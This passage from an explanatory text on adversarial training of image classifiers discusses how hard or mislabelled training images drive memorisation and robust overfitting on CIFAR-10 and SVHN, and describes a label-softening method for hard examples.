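|---|---|---|
| none | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images lowered natural accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points. The experiment removed each natural image together with its whole ball, so the result does not show the effect of the unperturbed image alone. It does show that the choice of natural images can matter as much as their number.

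Hyungyu Lee and colleagues argue that the network can only memorise hard examples in adversarial training. Under attack, it could correctly classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, but none when they were left out. Ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 77.60% natural accuracy. Adversarial training on the same images gave 19.92% natural accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is lower than random guessing would give.

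#### The theorem

Their theoretical model has two kinds of input. Normal inputs have one strong feature and many weak ones, much as in the two-feature model. Hard inputs have a memorisation feature in place of the strong one, which looks strong in training but is weak on new data. Adversarial training ignores the ordinary weak features and divides its weight between the strong feature and the memorisation feature, in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard inputs.

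According to the theorem, adding hard inputs to training raises natural accuracy but lowers robust accuracy on unseen hard inputs. The memorisation feature still points slightly towards the correct label on a new input, so using it helps natural accuracy a little. But the attack shifts the feature by more than its mean, which makes it point away from the correct label. According to a companion theorem, both accuracies fall on normal inputs.

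For example, suppose the feature has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1 on unseen hard inputs, ε is 0.5, and the classifier has a constant offset of 0.2. If hard inputs increase from 10% to 50% of the training set, natural accuracy on unseen hard inputs rises from 50.8% to 53.8%, while robust accuracy falls from 46.7% to 35.0%.

The offset matters more than *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges. If it is zero, changing the proportion of hard inputs only rescales the score and does not change any decision. The two classes in the model are mirror images of each other, so one would expect an offset of zero. The model also assumes that hard inputs have only features that fail on new data under attack. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

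#### Softer labels for harder images

Removing more than about 20% of the images, starting with the hardest, began to undo the improvement in robust accuracy, and the best cut-off depended on ε. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but soften the labels of the hard ones. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class. Their method first counts each image's errors for 90 epochs and rescales the counts to a difficulty s between 0 and 1. The target probability then becomes

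1 − (1 − λ)s,

where λ is the target for the hardest image, and the other classes share the remainder. With λ = 0.7, an image of difficulty 0.5 has a target of 0.85. The network has less reason to memorise an image if the target is less extreme.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under a strong adaptive attack from 51.80% to 54.03%, with almost no change in natural accuracy. Softening all labels by the same average amount gave only 51.99%. With TRADES, the gain was 1.1 points. On SVHN, accuracy rose by nearly 24 points under PGD but by only 6.8 under the stronger attack, so softer labels may also make PGD less effective.

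Other experiments support the link between hard images and late overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranks images by their average loss under attack. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous or mislabelled. The loss fell fastest on the easiest images early in adversarial training, then fastest on the hard ones later, while robust test error rose. Training on the 10,000 easiest images produced no such late rise.

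Discarding hard images is still not the obvious remedy, because adding them can improve robust accuracy, though only if training stops early. Liu, Huang and colleagues found this when they started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones.
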